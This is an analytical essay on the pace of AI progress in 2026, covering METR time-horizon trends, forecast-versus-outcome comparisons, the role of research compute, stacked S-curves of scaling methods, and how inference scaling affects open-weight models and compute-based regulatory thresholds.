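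METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the trend that Whitfill and colleagues used. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach one month, or about 167 working hours, around September 2027. Even the forecast without a slowdown had put this in 2029.

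Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with outcomes and found that most people had underestimated it (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
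| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In early 2025, Todd did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. His results are a reason for caution about predicting a slowdown from general principles, since forecasters who expected progress to return to its old pace have recently done badly.

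All three sources measure progress over time but not how much developers spent to achieve it, so they can't show whether each tenfold increase in compute still yields as much progress as before. Reasoning models arrived together with more RL training and more inference compute, so faster progress could come from better returns or from higher spending. METR's time horizons, for example, don't account for inference spending.

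METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring returns because, as The Indian Express reports, it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. Anthropic therefore gained more from each increase in training compute than it used to, but better algorithms would produce this result even if the gain from compute alone had stayed the same or shrunk.

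Training compute is also only part of what Anthropic spends on research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Once he includes growth in research compute, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with the roughly 80 per cent METR suggested. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in the year to mid-2026. Under the formula, five times the research compute would double the rate of progress with no extra labour, although some of the increase only made up for ideas getting harder to find.

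This also supports the model of Whitfill and colleagues, which uses all research compute as its input. For the model to explain why time horizons double every 3.6 months instead of every seven, research compute would have to grow about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Anthropic's fivefold increase in spending, combined with chips that provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, would give about sevenfold growth. On this reading, faster growth in research compute partly explains the recent acceleration, and progress would slow sharply once that compute stopped growing so fast. One company's accounts are weak evidence for this, since METR's trend includes models from several developers.

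### Benchmarks and real work

Some of the measured progress may also not carry over to practical work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that AI is far less capable inside companies than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October 2026, and that it reached 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours.

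Those rates imply a time horizon of a little over two hours in October, against up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's figures gives a rough March horizon of 50 minutes, which would mean a doubling every five months. But the horizon at 80 per cent reliability barely moved from about 15 minutes. Naam's criticism is therefore strong for work that has to be reliable and weaker for the general pace of improvement. In February, Ord had made the related point that RL training helps mainly with tasks whose results software can check, so benchmarks now represent other abilities less well than before.

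Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, draw the opposite conclusion from METR's findings. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Even the one who expected the fastest progress had previously given it only a 50 per cent chance before 2029. If they are right, algorithmic efficiency may grow fast enough to make up for flat spending, and the slowdown in the worked example would not happen on schedule.

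Ord's forecast remains open mainly because he expects the slowdown in 2027 or later, so fast progress in 2026 does not contradict it. Kaplan's view that algorithms have mattered more than compute in recent years does not contradict it either. To test the forecast, a developer would have to train models with a fixed method at several levels of compute, including the largest it can afford, and report how much each tenfold increase added to practical ability. If the gains stayed as large as in 2020–2025, Ord would be wrong about the technical returns. Without such data, it would be hard to tell whether a slowdown in 2027 came from diminishing returns or from something else, such as a shortage of chips or a deliberate pause.

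### Stacked S-curves

Each way of using compute may stop producing gains while AI progress as a whole continues. Under Moore's law, individual chip technologies reached their limits, but new ones replaced them and the long-term trend stayed exponential. Ord accepts that AI could follow the same pattern, with pretraining, RL training, inference scaling and later methods forming a series of stacked S-curves.

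Suppose a new method adds 2 points of capability in its first year, 6 in its second, 2 in its third and nothing afterwards. If a new method starts every two years, total progress settles at 4 to 6 points a year and can continue indefinitely. If one method doesn't arrive, progress falls to 2 points, then to zero, and recovers only when the next one starts. Progress looks normal until the gap, so a long steady trend does not show that the next method is ready.

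The two lines Epoch AI fitted, with a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models, are what one would expect if a second S-curve started in 2024. West asked Ord whether continued progress through 2026 would be evidence of another S-curve. Ord thought it would be hard to tell, because the existing methods still had room to grow and a lot of new compute was about to become available.

A new method is also cheap to scale at first, as RL training was, which makes stacking more plausible while budgets are limited. But stacking is also a reason to expect uneven progress, since nobody can schedule the discovery of a new method. Ord concludes that because new methods may not always arrive in time, people should expect somewhat less from scaling than if the old trend were certain to continue.

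### What changes when the cost moves to use

Forecasts of AI's effects depend on how many copies of a model can work at once and how capable the model is. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 operations over 100 days, the finished model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. The chips that trained the model could then run about 580,000 copies. If the hardest tasks take 100 parallel attempts each, the same chips can work on only about 5,800 of them at a time.

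A developer that reaches a new level of ability through inference scaling would therefore have only a few expensive AI workers at first, whereas one that got there through pretraining could have a very large number immediately. This would give other people more time to adapt, but not much, because if costs fall fivefold each year, a hundredfold cost disadvantage disappears in just under three years. Research agents would also compete with customers for chips. At OpenAI, the usage level that marks the top tenth of researchers rose by 105 per cent between September and October 2026.

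The shift also affects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer covers the upfront cost, but users must pay for their own inference. Ord argued in his governance essay for Forethought that heavy inference scaling makes such models less useful to people without large amounts of compute, and so reduces both the benefits and the dangers of releasing them. Stolen weights would lose value for the same reason. But a government or large company with its own data centres could use extra inference to get better performance from an open model than its developer had measured before release.

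Legal thresholds based on training compute become less reliable. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and RL. Neither law counts the compute that customers use afterwards. By Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rates, a model just below the European threshold could, with enough inference, perform like one well above it. Better algorithms cause a separate problem, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the Californian threshold.

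Lower thresholds would cover more of these models, but also many weak ones that used inefficient methods. Tadepalli's analysis supports regulating a company's total research compute instead of individual training runs. That would include experiments and the AI agents that help run them, which are becoming a larger part of developers' progress. This approach would still miss a customer who buys an ordinary model and spends a thousand times the usual amount on one task, so regulators concerned about this would need to test models at high inference budgets or monitor very large purchases of compute.
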